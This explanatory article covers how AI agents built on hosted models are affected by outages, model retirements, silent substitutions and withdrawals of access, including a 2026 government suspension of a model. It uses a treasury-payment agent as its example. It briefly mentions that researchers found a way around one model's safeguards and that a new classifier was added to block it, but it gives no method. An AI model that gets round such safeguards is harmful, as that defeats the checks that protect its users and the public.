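# What happens to an AI agent when its hosted model is withdrawn, downgraded or switched

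## How an agent depends on a hosted model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may read a file, query a database or send a payment, then use the result to choose its next action. For each choice, most agents send a request over the network to a hosted model, which runs on the machines of a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The customer pays for these requests but never has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds.

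A customer who doesn't have a hosted model's weights cannot keep a copy of it. The provider can shut the model down on a published date, limit who may use it, change how it runs, or serve another model under the same name. Access can also end without a scheduled date, as it did worldwide for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. An agent can act for days with nobody reading its replies, so a model change that a chat user may well notice could go unnoticed.

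Suppose a small furniture importer uses a treasury agent to pay supplier invoices from its bank account and manage its spare cash in a bond fund. The agent may buy more of the fund when the account is full and sell some when invoices fall due. These two jobs fail differently. An unpaid invoice can usually wait a day, but selling a falling investment may be more urgent, and a payment to the wrong account is hard to recover.

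### One step, from prompt to payment

The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that holds the prompts, tools, limits, retries and logs. It begins each step by assembling a prompt. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's coding agent adds the user's input to a set of written instructions and sends both to the model for a response. The treasury agent's prompt might contain its role description, its standing rules (pay only against a purchase order, keep two months' wages in cash), some notes about the supplier, the text of an invoice for €4,200, and a list of the available tools. The importer controls both the scaffold and what goes into the prompt.

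The importer's control ends when the scaffold sends the prompt and the name of a model to a network address. The provider determines which machine handles the request, which weights that machine has loaded, which safety classifiers screen the text, and how the machine samples each next word from the model's probabilities. The importer sees only a reply or an error.

A model's reply that requests a tool call has a fixed form. Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent* describes a reply with the stop reason "tool_use" and a block containing the tool's name, a unique identifier and a structured input. For the treasury agent, the tool might be "pay_invoice" and the input a payee, an account number and an amount. The scaffold parses these fields, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that the input conforms to the tool's schema.

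Control is now back with the importer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model emits a request, and money moves only when the importer's code sends the order to the bank. That code can first check that €4,200 is below the company's limit for payments without a human signature, say €10,000. After sending the order, it returns the bank's answer to the model under the same identifier, adds a line to the log, and calls the model again.

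Providers sometimes run other parts of an agent besides the model. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists web search among the tools that Anthropic executes on its own infrastructure. An importer that uses this search to check new suppliers would lose it if it lost access to Anthropic. OpenAI also runs much of the scaffold for agents that use its Agents API, which entered public beta on 10 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI runs the sessions, compresses long histories and handles recovery after failures.

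OpenAI explains that Codex sends each new message to the model together with the conversation so far, including earlier tool calls. A scaffold that works this way can switch to a different model between calls, even partway through a task. The new model receives the previous model's tool calls as part of the history, and there may be nothing to show that another model made them unless the scaffold adds a label.

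Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, put the step into formulas. Their agent proposes ways to recover from faults in a process plant, but the structure carries over to invoices. Without the time index, and with D for the model of the plant's behaviour, it reads:

p = Φ(x, f, R(K, x, f), h)

â ~ π_θ(· | p)

z = V(x, â, K, D)

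The function Φ builds the prompt p from the current state x, the event f that needs attention, relevant records that R retrieves from a knowledge store K, and feedback h on earlier failed attempts. For the importer, x would be the bank balance and f the arrival of the invoice. The model π, with weights θ, then proposes an action â. A separate validator V checks the proposal against the records and, if one is available, a simulation of the action's effects. The action goes ahead only if V accepts it. Otherwise, the scaffold adds the reason to h and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If they all fail, a safety routine that engineers prepared in advance takes over.

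The weights θ appear in only one of the three lines. The model can be replaced without changing the prompt builder, the records or the validator, but every proposal that reaches the validator then comes from a different source. How much harm a poor replacement can do depends heavily on what V checks. For example, a validator that checks only the amount will pass a payment of the right size to the wrong supplier.

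### What stays when the model changes

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, offer a compact notation for all this. With S in place of their letter Σ, an agent is a triple:

A = (M, S, P)

An agent can be written as A = (M, S, P), where M is the language model, S is the carried state and P is the task protocol. The carried state consists of the role description, memories of past interactions and standing rules. The task protocol consists of the task specification, the prompt format and the framing of the situation. A model change replaces M with M′ and leaves S and P unchanged, giving A′ = (M′, S, P). In the treasury agent, S includes the rule about purchase orders and perhaps a note that one supplier tends to send the same invoice twice. P includes the layout of the incoming invoices and the answer format the scaffold requires.

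Operators commonly load the old S onto the new M and expect the same agent. Kang and colleagues call this an untested assumption, and in their own compliance experiment it held for one pair of models and failed for two. Because a model's replies vary from run to run, they run the same (M, S, P) in two independent sessions and count a difference between A and A′ as drift only if it exceeds the difference between those two sessions. So even if M′ scores well on benchmarks and the notes in S improve its work, the importer's agent may still treat a doubtful invoice differently from the way it did last week.

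S often outlives M. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, observe that a memory store may grow for months or years while the models around it change much sooner. Rebuilding the store costs money and the original records may be gone, so the new model often inherits the existing store. Some stores keep full transcripts, or chunks of them for search. Others keep facts in a fixed schema, or summaries that the old model wrote. Summaries carry a particular risk because the old model chose what to omit. If it left out the supplier's habit of invoicing twice, no later model can recover that from the summary alone. Goyal and Ray note that after such a handover the program still starts and the database still returns results, and no migration error warns anyone that performance has dropped.

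The triple leaves out the scaffold, the code that executes actions, which matters when deciding where the importer should write its rules. "No payment above €10,000 without a signature" can be a sentence in the prompt, S, or a check in the scaffold that blocks the payment. The check works whichever model is answering, while the sentence depends on the model following it, and M′ may give it less weight than M did.

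S and P also stay the same only if the customer keeps them itself. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the Assistants API, an older interface for building agents, shut down on 26 August 2026, and that Agent Builder and the prompts customers store with OpenAI are scheduled to end on 30 November 2026. Sometimes a new model also requires changes to the surrounding code. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, accepts no custom temperature (the setting for how random the replies are) and supports tool calls only through the Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface. An importer that moves to Astra from an older model may have to rewrite part of its scaffold at the same time. If payments then go wrong, it will be hard to tell whether the new model or the rewritten scaffold is responsible.

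### Names and routes

How much a provider can change without any action by the customer depends first on the model name in the request. A snapshot is a name fixed to one version of a model, while an alias is a name the provider may point at a newer version. The two can look almost identical. On Anthropic's own API, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes the belief that undated names from version 4.6 onwards follow the newest model as a common misconception.

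Google's "gemini-3.5-flash" is a stable model, while "gemini-flash-latest" is an alias that Google switches with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. On 19 May 2026 the alias moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to a copy of the release notes at Tech Dev Notes (2026). OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" first appears in the company's *Changelog* (2026) on 5 May 2026, and OpenAI had updated it four times by 7 October. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

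A snapshot does not fix everything that affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic holds the weights and configuration constant for each name, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change. Anthropic says such an update is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. Google says its stable models "usually don't change". In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster without changing its weights. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a fault in image encoding that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released three days earlier, interpreted pictures. The models' names did not change. A treasury agent that used either model to read scanned invoices could have read them less reliably in those three days, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. M is therefore best understood as everything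 behind the model's name, including both the weights and the system that serves them.

An agent also depends on the route its requests take to the model. The importer can call the provider's own address directly or use a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, which has offered GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 since 1 June 2026 through an interface compatible with OpenAI's own. A model's name may differ by route. Bedrock puts "anthropic." in front of Anthropic's names, whereas Claude Platform on AWS, a separate offering, uses them exactly as Anthropic publishes them, according to AWS's *Available models*. The importer can also use a gateway, a program that stands between the customer and one or more providers and forwards each request. In its instructions for Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic points out that the setting for a gateway's address changes where requests go but not which model answers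 them. However, whoever runs the gateway could change the model name in a request, so the customer has to trust each additional company on the route.

Replacing M in code has become easy. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the Codex scaffold as independent of any particular model because it uses Open Responses, a shared specification for model interfaces. A developer can switch the model and keep the agent loop. This makes it easy to leave a provider that has failed, but also to install a model that nobody has tested with the agent's own rules and memory.

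### Ways for the model to change

An outage is a temporary failure of the service. A withdrawal removes access outside the published schedule, for everyone or for one customer, while a retirement is a shutdown announced for a published date. In an announced replacement, requests go to a new model and the customer could have learned of the change. In an undisclosed substitution, a model or configuration other than the one named answers the request, and nobody tells the customer.

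| Change | Notice given | Does an error appear? | Who decides | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Usually none | Usually: an error code or a timeout | Usually nobody; the provider repairs it | Yes, when service returns |
| Withdrawal | Little or none | Usually: the service refuses the call | The provider, a supplier or a government | Sometimes, but rarely by the customer alone |
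| Retirement | A published date, often months ahead | Yes, after that date | The provider | Rarely; some customers may arrange dedicated capacity |
| Announced replacement | From weeks ahead to the day itself | Usually not | The provider for an alias; the customer for a snapshot | Yes, while the old snapshot remains available |
| Undisclosed substitution | None | Usually not | The provider or a gateway operator | Only after the customer finds out |

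Notice periods vary widely. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it. A revoked key stops working within a few seconds, according to OpenAI's *API Overview*. Customers can also cut off their own access. Since July 2026 they have been able to set a hard monthly spending cap, and once spending reaches it, the affected calls return an error.

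The table's most important column is the one about errors. A missing model usually produces an error, which code can detect and respond to by stopping payments and alerting a person. OpenAI returns code 503 when a model is temporarily overloaded, and Google Cloud gives customers a short procedure for resolving the errors that follow a retirement date. A changed model keeps returning replies that parse, with amounts under the limit, so the bank accepts the orders and the log shows nothing unusual. If the new model is worse at spotting duplicate invoices, the importer may not find out until it notices money missing from its bank account.

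A changed model can still cause an error if it returns its answer in a form that the scaffold cannot parse. Vyas and colleagues think this is more likely than a decline in reasoning and easier to detect, though they offer no measurements. A missing model may also go unnoticed. The setting "best" in Claude Code selects Anthropic's Fable model if the customer has access to it, and otherwise the same model as the setting "opus". Any scaffold that catches an error from its first-choice model and sends the request to a fallback model does much the same. The importer would have noticed an interruption, but because the invoices are still paid, it may not notice that the model has changed.

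## Outages and what a running agent does when calls fail

When calls to a hosted model fail, the scaffold has to try again, wait or give up. If the agent controls a bank account, the wrong choice can cost money.

### From a failed call to a half-finished task

Suppose the importer's treasury agent has to pay the €4,200 invoice and the bank account is running low. The agent reads the invoice, finds the purchase order and sells €5,000 of the bond fund. It then calls the model for the next step, which should be to schedule the payment, but the call fails.

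A failed call may return an error code. During an Anthropic outage on 3 September 2026, callers received code 529, "Overloaded", according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Scaffolds normally retry only errors that look temporary, since resending a request won't fix a revoked key. But the code can be wrong. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI incorrectly rejected Codex requests with code 429 (OpenAI, 2026), which normally means that a customer has sent too many requests. A customer who trusted the code might have cut its traffic unnecessarily.

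A call can also fail without returning a code. In the same incident, requests to OpenAI's Responses API took longer than normal to begin producing a reply. A scaffold with a 30-second limit, for example, would record a timeout even though the provider may still be working on the answer. Abandoning a call to the model is fairly harmless, since a reply doesn't transfer money by itself, though the importer may pay for a reply it never reads, and a retry may produce a different one.

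The scaffold then waits a second and tries again, doubling the wait after each failure: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. This is called exponential backoff. Programmers usually add a random amount to each wait so that thousands of customers whose calls failed together don't all retry at once. Five retries add up to 31 seconds of waiting, which is long enough to outlast a brief fault but not the incident of 4 March 2026, when OpenAI's API had elevated error rates for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

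Retries can also make an outage worse. Suppose customers send a provider 100 new requests a second and a fault cuts its capacity to 80. If customers retry each failed request up to three times, the total load L settles where

L = 100(1 + f + f² + f³), with f = 1 − 80/L

Here f is the share of attempts that fail. Solving for the load gives about 240 requests a second, three times what the provider can serve, and a fifth of the customers' original requests still fail after four attempts. Engineers call this a retry storm. Rejecting a request also takes some computing power, so a real storm may be worse than calculated. Retries at several layers of software multiply the load further. If a library makes three attempts and the scaffold calls the library four times, a single step can produce twelve requests.

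Backoff helps during a short fault because many retries arrive after the fault has ended, but during a long one it only delays the extra load. A scaffold therefore also needs a limit on total retries, or a circuit breaker, which stops all calls for a few minutes after repeated failures.

When the last retry fails, the treasury agent has sold part of the fund but has not paid the invoice. If the scaffold kept the conversation only in memory and restarts the task, the agent may sell another €5,000. Checking the bank balance may not prevent this, because the proceeds of a fund sale can take a day or more to arrive. A scaffold that saves the conversation and every completed action can resume from the point after the sale. It should still reread the balance and the list of unpaid invoices first, because somebody at the importer may have since paid the supplier by hand.

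The model may also fail again soon after the agent resumes. In one incident, OpenAI traced errors in ChatGPT, its API and Codex to an incompatible configuration update. The first period of errors ended at 2:50 a.m. Pacific time, and a second began at about 4:24 a.m. An agent that restarted a long task at 3:00 a.m. could have lost it again.

### A payment that may have gone through

A timeout is much more dangerous on a call to the bank. Suppose the scaffold sends the order for €4,200 and gets no response for 30 seconds. The order may never have reached the bank, the bank may still be processing it, or the bank may have paid the supplier and sent a confirmation that got lost. The scaffold sees the same timeout in all three cases. Retrying is right if the order never arrived, but if the bank has already paid, it sends the supplier another €4,200.

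The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the scaffold attaches to the order. With a key for this invoice, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The scaffold creates the key, saves it to disk, and sends the order with the key attached.
2. The bank finds no earlier order with that key. It records the key, pays the supplier, and stores the result.
3. The confirmation gets lost, and the scaffold times out.
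4. The scaffold sends the same order with the same key.
5. The bank finds the key in its records and returns the stored result without paying again.

The key prevents duplicate payments only if the bank checks it and keeps it until the retry arrives. The bank also has to record the key and the payment as a single operation, or a crash between the two could still produce a duplicate. The importer's scaffold must save the key before it sends the first order, because if it crashes and restarts with a new key, the retry is in effect a second order.

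When a language model makes the payment calls, it's safer to build the key from the supplier and invoice number than from the identifier on each tool call, because the supplier and invoice number stay the same across retries and changes of model. Suppose the scaffold reports "payment failed: timeout" to the model, and the model calls the payment tool again. The new call has a new identifier, so if that identifier were the key, the bank would treat the call as a new payment. The same thing can happen when a task restarts after an outage, or when a different model takes over partway through.

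The wording of the error also affects what the model does next. "Payment failed" is false if the bank has already paid, and it may lead the model to try another route, such as a company card, where the bank's key can't prevent a second payment. "Outcome unknown: check the payment's status before trying again" is accurate and gives the right next step.

Some banks and suppliers may not accept keys, in which case the scaffold can put the invoice number in the payment reference and search recent transactions before it retries. This check is less reliable, because a payment still in progress may not appear in the search. For an invoice that can wait a day, the importer should probably have the scaffold stop and ask a person. An order to sell a falling investment is harder to handle, since waiting could lose money and a duplicate sale could leave the importer with less of the fund than it wanted.

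### How often calls fail

Small failure rates add up over a long task. If each call fails with probability 0.2%, independently of the others, the chance that a 50-call task meets at least one failure is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If failures were independent, a single retry would nearly solve the problem, since two failures in a row would occur only four times in a million. But outages make calls fail in clusters. Suppose the same 0.2% failure rate comes entirely from hour-long outages, about 17.5 a year, and the task takes ten minutes. Only about 0.23% of tasks then run into an outage, but those that do will probably exhaust their retries. The average error rate alone doesn't show which of these situations an importer is in.

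Providers publish some availability figures. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports 90-day uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai, or roughly 8 and 13 hours of downtime. Both figures are for the browser and app products, but an agent calls the API, which can fail at different times.

Incident counts look much worse. For January 2026, IsDown's *AI systems status report January 2026* (2026) lists 24 official incidents at Anthropic, totaling about 88.8 hours, and 14 at OpenAI, totaling about 44.8 hours. Anthropic's total is 12% of the month if none of its incidents overlapped. But an incident may involve only one model or a modest rise in errors, so most customers' calls may succeed while it remains open. IsDown, which sells outage monitoring, also warns against comparing providers directly because they differ so much in size. Its table shows zeros for Google Gemini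 and xAI, which could reflect what those companies choose to post as well as how reliable they are.

Recovery times are more useful for deciding how long an agent should retry. IsDown gives a typical resolution time of 30 to 60 minutes for both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Anthropic's average was 221 minutes, so a few long incidents must account for much of the total. A scaffold that retries for an hour would outlast many incidents but still fail during the long ones, which matter most.

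*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers incidents within Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the primary cause of incidents in language-model services, and that the time needed to mitigate them differed significantly from other cloud services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 high-severity incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. The people labelling the incidents agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An outage can have an ordinary trigger. The one on 4 March began when an OpenAI scheduling system carried out a large batch of queued infrastructure actions at once, which temporarily reduced the capacity available to the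 models.

### Two providers failing together

The obvious protection is a second provider. Suppose each provider is down 0.5% of the year, about 44 hours, which is close to the uptime figures above. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or about 0.2 hours.

Now let a share s of each provider's downtime come from a cause that takes out both. With u for the fraction of the year that each one is down, the joint downtime is approximately

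su + ((1 − s)u)²

For u = 0.005 and s = 0.1, the first term is 4.4 hours a year and the second is less than 0.2, for a total of about 4.6 hours. A second provider still removes nine-tenths of the importer's downtime. But the remaining downtime would be about twenty times what it would be if the two providers failed independently, and almost all of it would come from the shared cause.

A shared cause might be a data centre or cloud platform that both providers use, a gateway that carries all the importer's requests, or the importer's own internet connection. The importer can inspect the gateway and the connection, but it usually can't see which data centres its providers use.

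### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

Outages at single providers are common, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down at once. The table combines times and services from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’* and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

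| Service | Period of errors (Pacific time) | Where users met errors | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 to 9:16 a.m. | Website, API, Claude Code, Claude Cowork | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 to about 10:05 a.m. | APIs in two US regions, web, mobile, X | An outage at a compute center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 to 9:55 a.m., with a partial recovery | Several platforms | A routing error, for the first period |
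| Gemini | No confirmed outage | User reports only | None |

OpenAI applied a fix at about 8:17 a.m., but its status page later recorded another period of elevated errors. According to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, OpenAI's list included 15 components of ChatGPT and four of Codex. These accounts don't mention OpenAI's API, so an agent that called it directly may have kept working.

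There is little evidence of a Gemini outage. The outage tracker Downdetector recorded a spike in complaints, and IBTimes Australia reported that Google acknowledged a partial fault with newly created API keys. But CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no Gemini incident for that day in Google's cloud service history.

The evidence for an outage at Microsoft Azure is even weaker. BOL News said in an early report that Azure was down and might have caused the other failures. But according to ITPro, none of Azure, Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud reported downtime that day, and CircleID notes that Microsoft's public dashboard showed no widespread incident.

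A link between the Claude and Grok outages is more plausible. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, rents all the capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Errors at Claude and Grok began within about seven minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. But Engadget reported that Anthropic had not said whether its trouble was related to SpaceXAI's data centre. As of 4 September, Xinhua had found no public confirmation that the outages at the three companies had a common cause.

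OpenAI's errors began 80 minutes after Anthropic's, and the overlap could be a coincidence. In January, Anthropic had about 89 hours of incidents and OpenAI about 45. At those rates, chance alone would produce more than five hours of overlap in a month. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) labels the OpenAI incident minor, but IBTimes Australia reports that it drew more than 340,000 complaints on Downdetector, the most for ChatGPT in over a year.

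ITPro also describes a theory from users on X that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Nobody has confirmed this, and OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error. Such an overload is possible, though, and automatic failover, in which software sends requests to a second provider when the first one fails, could make it worse. Two providers that share no hardware could then fail together, because each one's customers use the other as their backup.

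The choice of backup would have made a large difference to the importer that morning. With Claude as its main model and Grok as its backup, the treasury agent could have faced errors from both for 2.8 hours, between 6:30 and 9:16 a.m. That is more than twelve times the joint downtime expected in a whole year if outages were independent.

Some customers depended on these companies indirectly. Lyon (2026), in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*, quotes a notice from the coding tool Cursor that listed its automations, cloud agents and review agents among the degraded services. Cursor blamed the degradation on problems at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia. A Cursor customer who kept a second coding tool as a backup would have needed to know which models that tool used.

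Forrester analyst Charlie Dai told ITPro that companies cannot assess such risks properly when providers leave the cause of overlapping failures unclear. The importer can estimate u in the formula above from its own logs, but it has little basis for choosing s.

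## Access withdrawn by governments, suppliers and account enforcement

A scaffold can wait out an outage, because the model becomes available again once the provider repairs the fault. Waiting may not help if the provider has decided to stop serving a customer, or if a government has ordered it to stop. The importer's treasury agent could lose its model this way in the middle of a payment, and the importer might be unable to regain access to the model.

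### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

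CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everybody because the order took effect at once and it could not reliably check nationality in real time. An API key identifies an account, which may belong to a company with employees from a dozen countries. When an agent is running unattended, it is unclear whose nationality would count. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

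It was 11:21 p.m. in much of western Europe when Anthropic received the order. A treasury agent there that depended on Fable 5 would have failed late on Friday night or early on Saturday, and the importer might not have checked its alerts until Monday.

The government's reasons are known mostly from second-hand accounts. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics about the national security concern, and that it understood the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government had seen a report by researchers at Amazon. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, says that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's directive. The firm calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

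Anthropic complied but disputed the decision. It argued that the reported weakness was narrow, that other public models could do the same things, and that routinely recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said that the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments, provided it uses a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, and that this order met none of those conditions.

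Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had produced "significant progress" and the company had committed to work with the government on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline.

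### What callers received during the suspension and after it

The best available account of the first evening comes from Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that he logged a last successful call to Fable 5 and then received a 404 error. This is one caller's experience, relayed by a minor site, and other customers may have seen something different.

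A 404 means "not found". Scaffolds don't normally retry it, so the agent at least stops. But a scaffold would normally get the same code if somebody had misspelled the model's name, so a programmer at the importer might have spent an hour looking for a typo before finding Anthropic's statement.

Anthropic did not say that it was redirecting Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8 during the suspension. Customers who wanted Opus 4.8 had to change the model name or use a scaffold that changed it automatically. Either way, an untested model would have been paying the importer's invoices.

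Customers also couldn't get around the suspension by using a gateway or a large cloud platform. devtake reports that Vercel suspended Fable 5 on its AI Gateway for all users and told them it didn't know "if or when" access would return. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services, customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry still had to wait, though *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that their access followed soon afterwards. Having several routes to the same model protects a customer if one route fails, but not if the model is withdrawn.

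Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse, with basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted. These are impressions, and nobody seems to have published a before-and-after test, but Anthropic's account of the classifier makes the complaint about coding credible. An agent that used Fable 5 to repair software could have passed all its tests on 11 June and been running on a different mixture of models, under the same name, on 2 July.

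The terms for subscribers also changed. Anthropic at first let subscribers use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly usage limit until 7 July, after which they would need usage credits. It later extended full access for paying subscribers to 12 July. An agent on a subscription could therefore have regained its model on 1 July and lost it again within two weeks if nobody bought credits.

### Nationality, region and ownership

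If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a US company with only American staff could have kept Fable 5 under the order. A US company with one foreign engineer would have had to keep that engineer away from the model. The European importer would have lost access, along with everyone else outside the US who wasn't a US citizen.

US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that the restriction may cover indirect use through API calls, internal tools and autonomous agents, because any of these can pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. The firm advises companies to search for the model in their aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, and to record when access stopped and which substitute they used. It also warns against switching models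 without a review, since promises to customers, data-handling rules or sector regulations may not allow the substitute.

A government can also cut off access to a model by restricting the customer instead of the provider. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a version of Claude without its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products. Claude was still running normally, so a contractor's agent would have received no error, and somebody who knew about the designation had to switch it off.

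Providers also set their own limits on access. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries it does not support, including China. Anthropic went further in September 2025, when it barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in regions where it doesn't sell. If a Chinese furniture maker bought 60% of the importer, the importer would become ineligible for Claude under that rule, even if its office, staff and treasury agent stayed the same. A change of ownership at a supplier can matter just as much.

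### Windsurf and Cursor

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity that it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was then trying to buy. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said his company had received less than five days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's users could still reach Claude with their own Anthropic API keys. OpenAI's purchase later fell through.

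Cursor, another coding tool, had much longer to prepare. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. It used a contract clause that let it cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the final day, which gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed.

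OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. As evidence, it cited two of Elon Musk's companies that are now part of SpaceX. It said Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk acquired it, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI did not complain about Cursor's own conduct and praised its team.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that he put OpenAI's models at about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. So Cursor as a whole was in little danger, but a developer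 who had built every workflow on an OpenAI model would have lost them all.

Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by supplying their own API keys and paying standard prices, or by going through Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock, but this would have restored only part of the product. Pipeline Mag's AI-generated article *OpenAI Cutting Off Cursor Shows Who Really Owns Your Coding Tool* (2026) reports, citing Cursor's documentation, that a personal key works in chat but not in Tab completion, which uses Cursor's built-in models. Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026) likewise warned that several features depend on model access that Cursor arranges.

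OpenAI did not carry out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without naming a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had by then renamed Cursor as Grok Build, and that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement adds stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but OpenAI has not described them. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

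OpenAI had said in August that it would not give Cursor any future models. If it kept to that, Cursor's customers could not use the GPT-6 models there from September until the new agreement, unless they used their own API keys.

Whether leaving early was a mistake depends on the cost of moving and the chance of a cutoff. Suppose that moving an agent to another supplier costs €3,000 if planned and €10,000 if rushed after a cutoff. Moving early is then worthwhile if the chance of a cutoff exceeds 30%, and in August most customers would reasonably have put it higher. Long notice also let customers test a replacement in September, keep the old model running, and switch only in the last days before 12 November. Anyone who did that would have paid for testing, then found on the day that no switch was necessary. Windsurf's customers had less than five days' notice, so they had little chance to do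 this.

In both cases the users were not party to the contract that governed access to the model. If the importer bought its treasury agent from a software company, it would probably never see that company's agreement with the model provider. It might learn from the news that the agreement had a change-of-control clause.

### Blocked accounts

Providers also withdraw access from individual customers who appear to have broken their rules. They generally find these customers with software that scores each account on signals such as the content of requests, the volume of traffic, the payment details and the program making the calls. A high enough score can lead to a warning, a review by a person, or an immediate block. Providers rarely publish the exact signals because abusers would learn how to avoid them.

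Even an accurate detector will block many innocent customers if real abuse is rare. Let a be the share of accounts that break the rules, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent accounts that it flags by mistake. The proportion of blocked accounts that are innocent is

f(1 − a) / [f(1 − a) + da]

If one account in a thousand is abusive, and a detector catches 95% of abusive accounts but wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand, then about 51% of the accounts it blocks are innocent. These numbers are invented, and providers' real error rates may be much better or worse. But an appeal matters even when the detector is good, because innocent accounts can still make up a large share of those it blocks.

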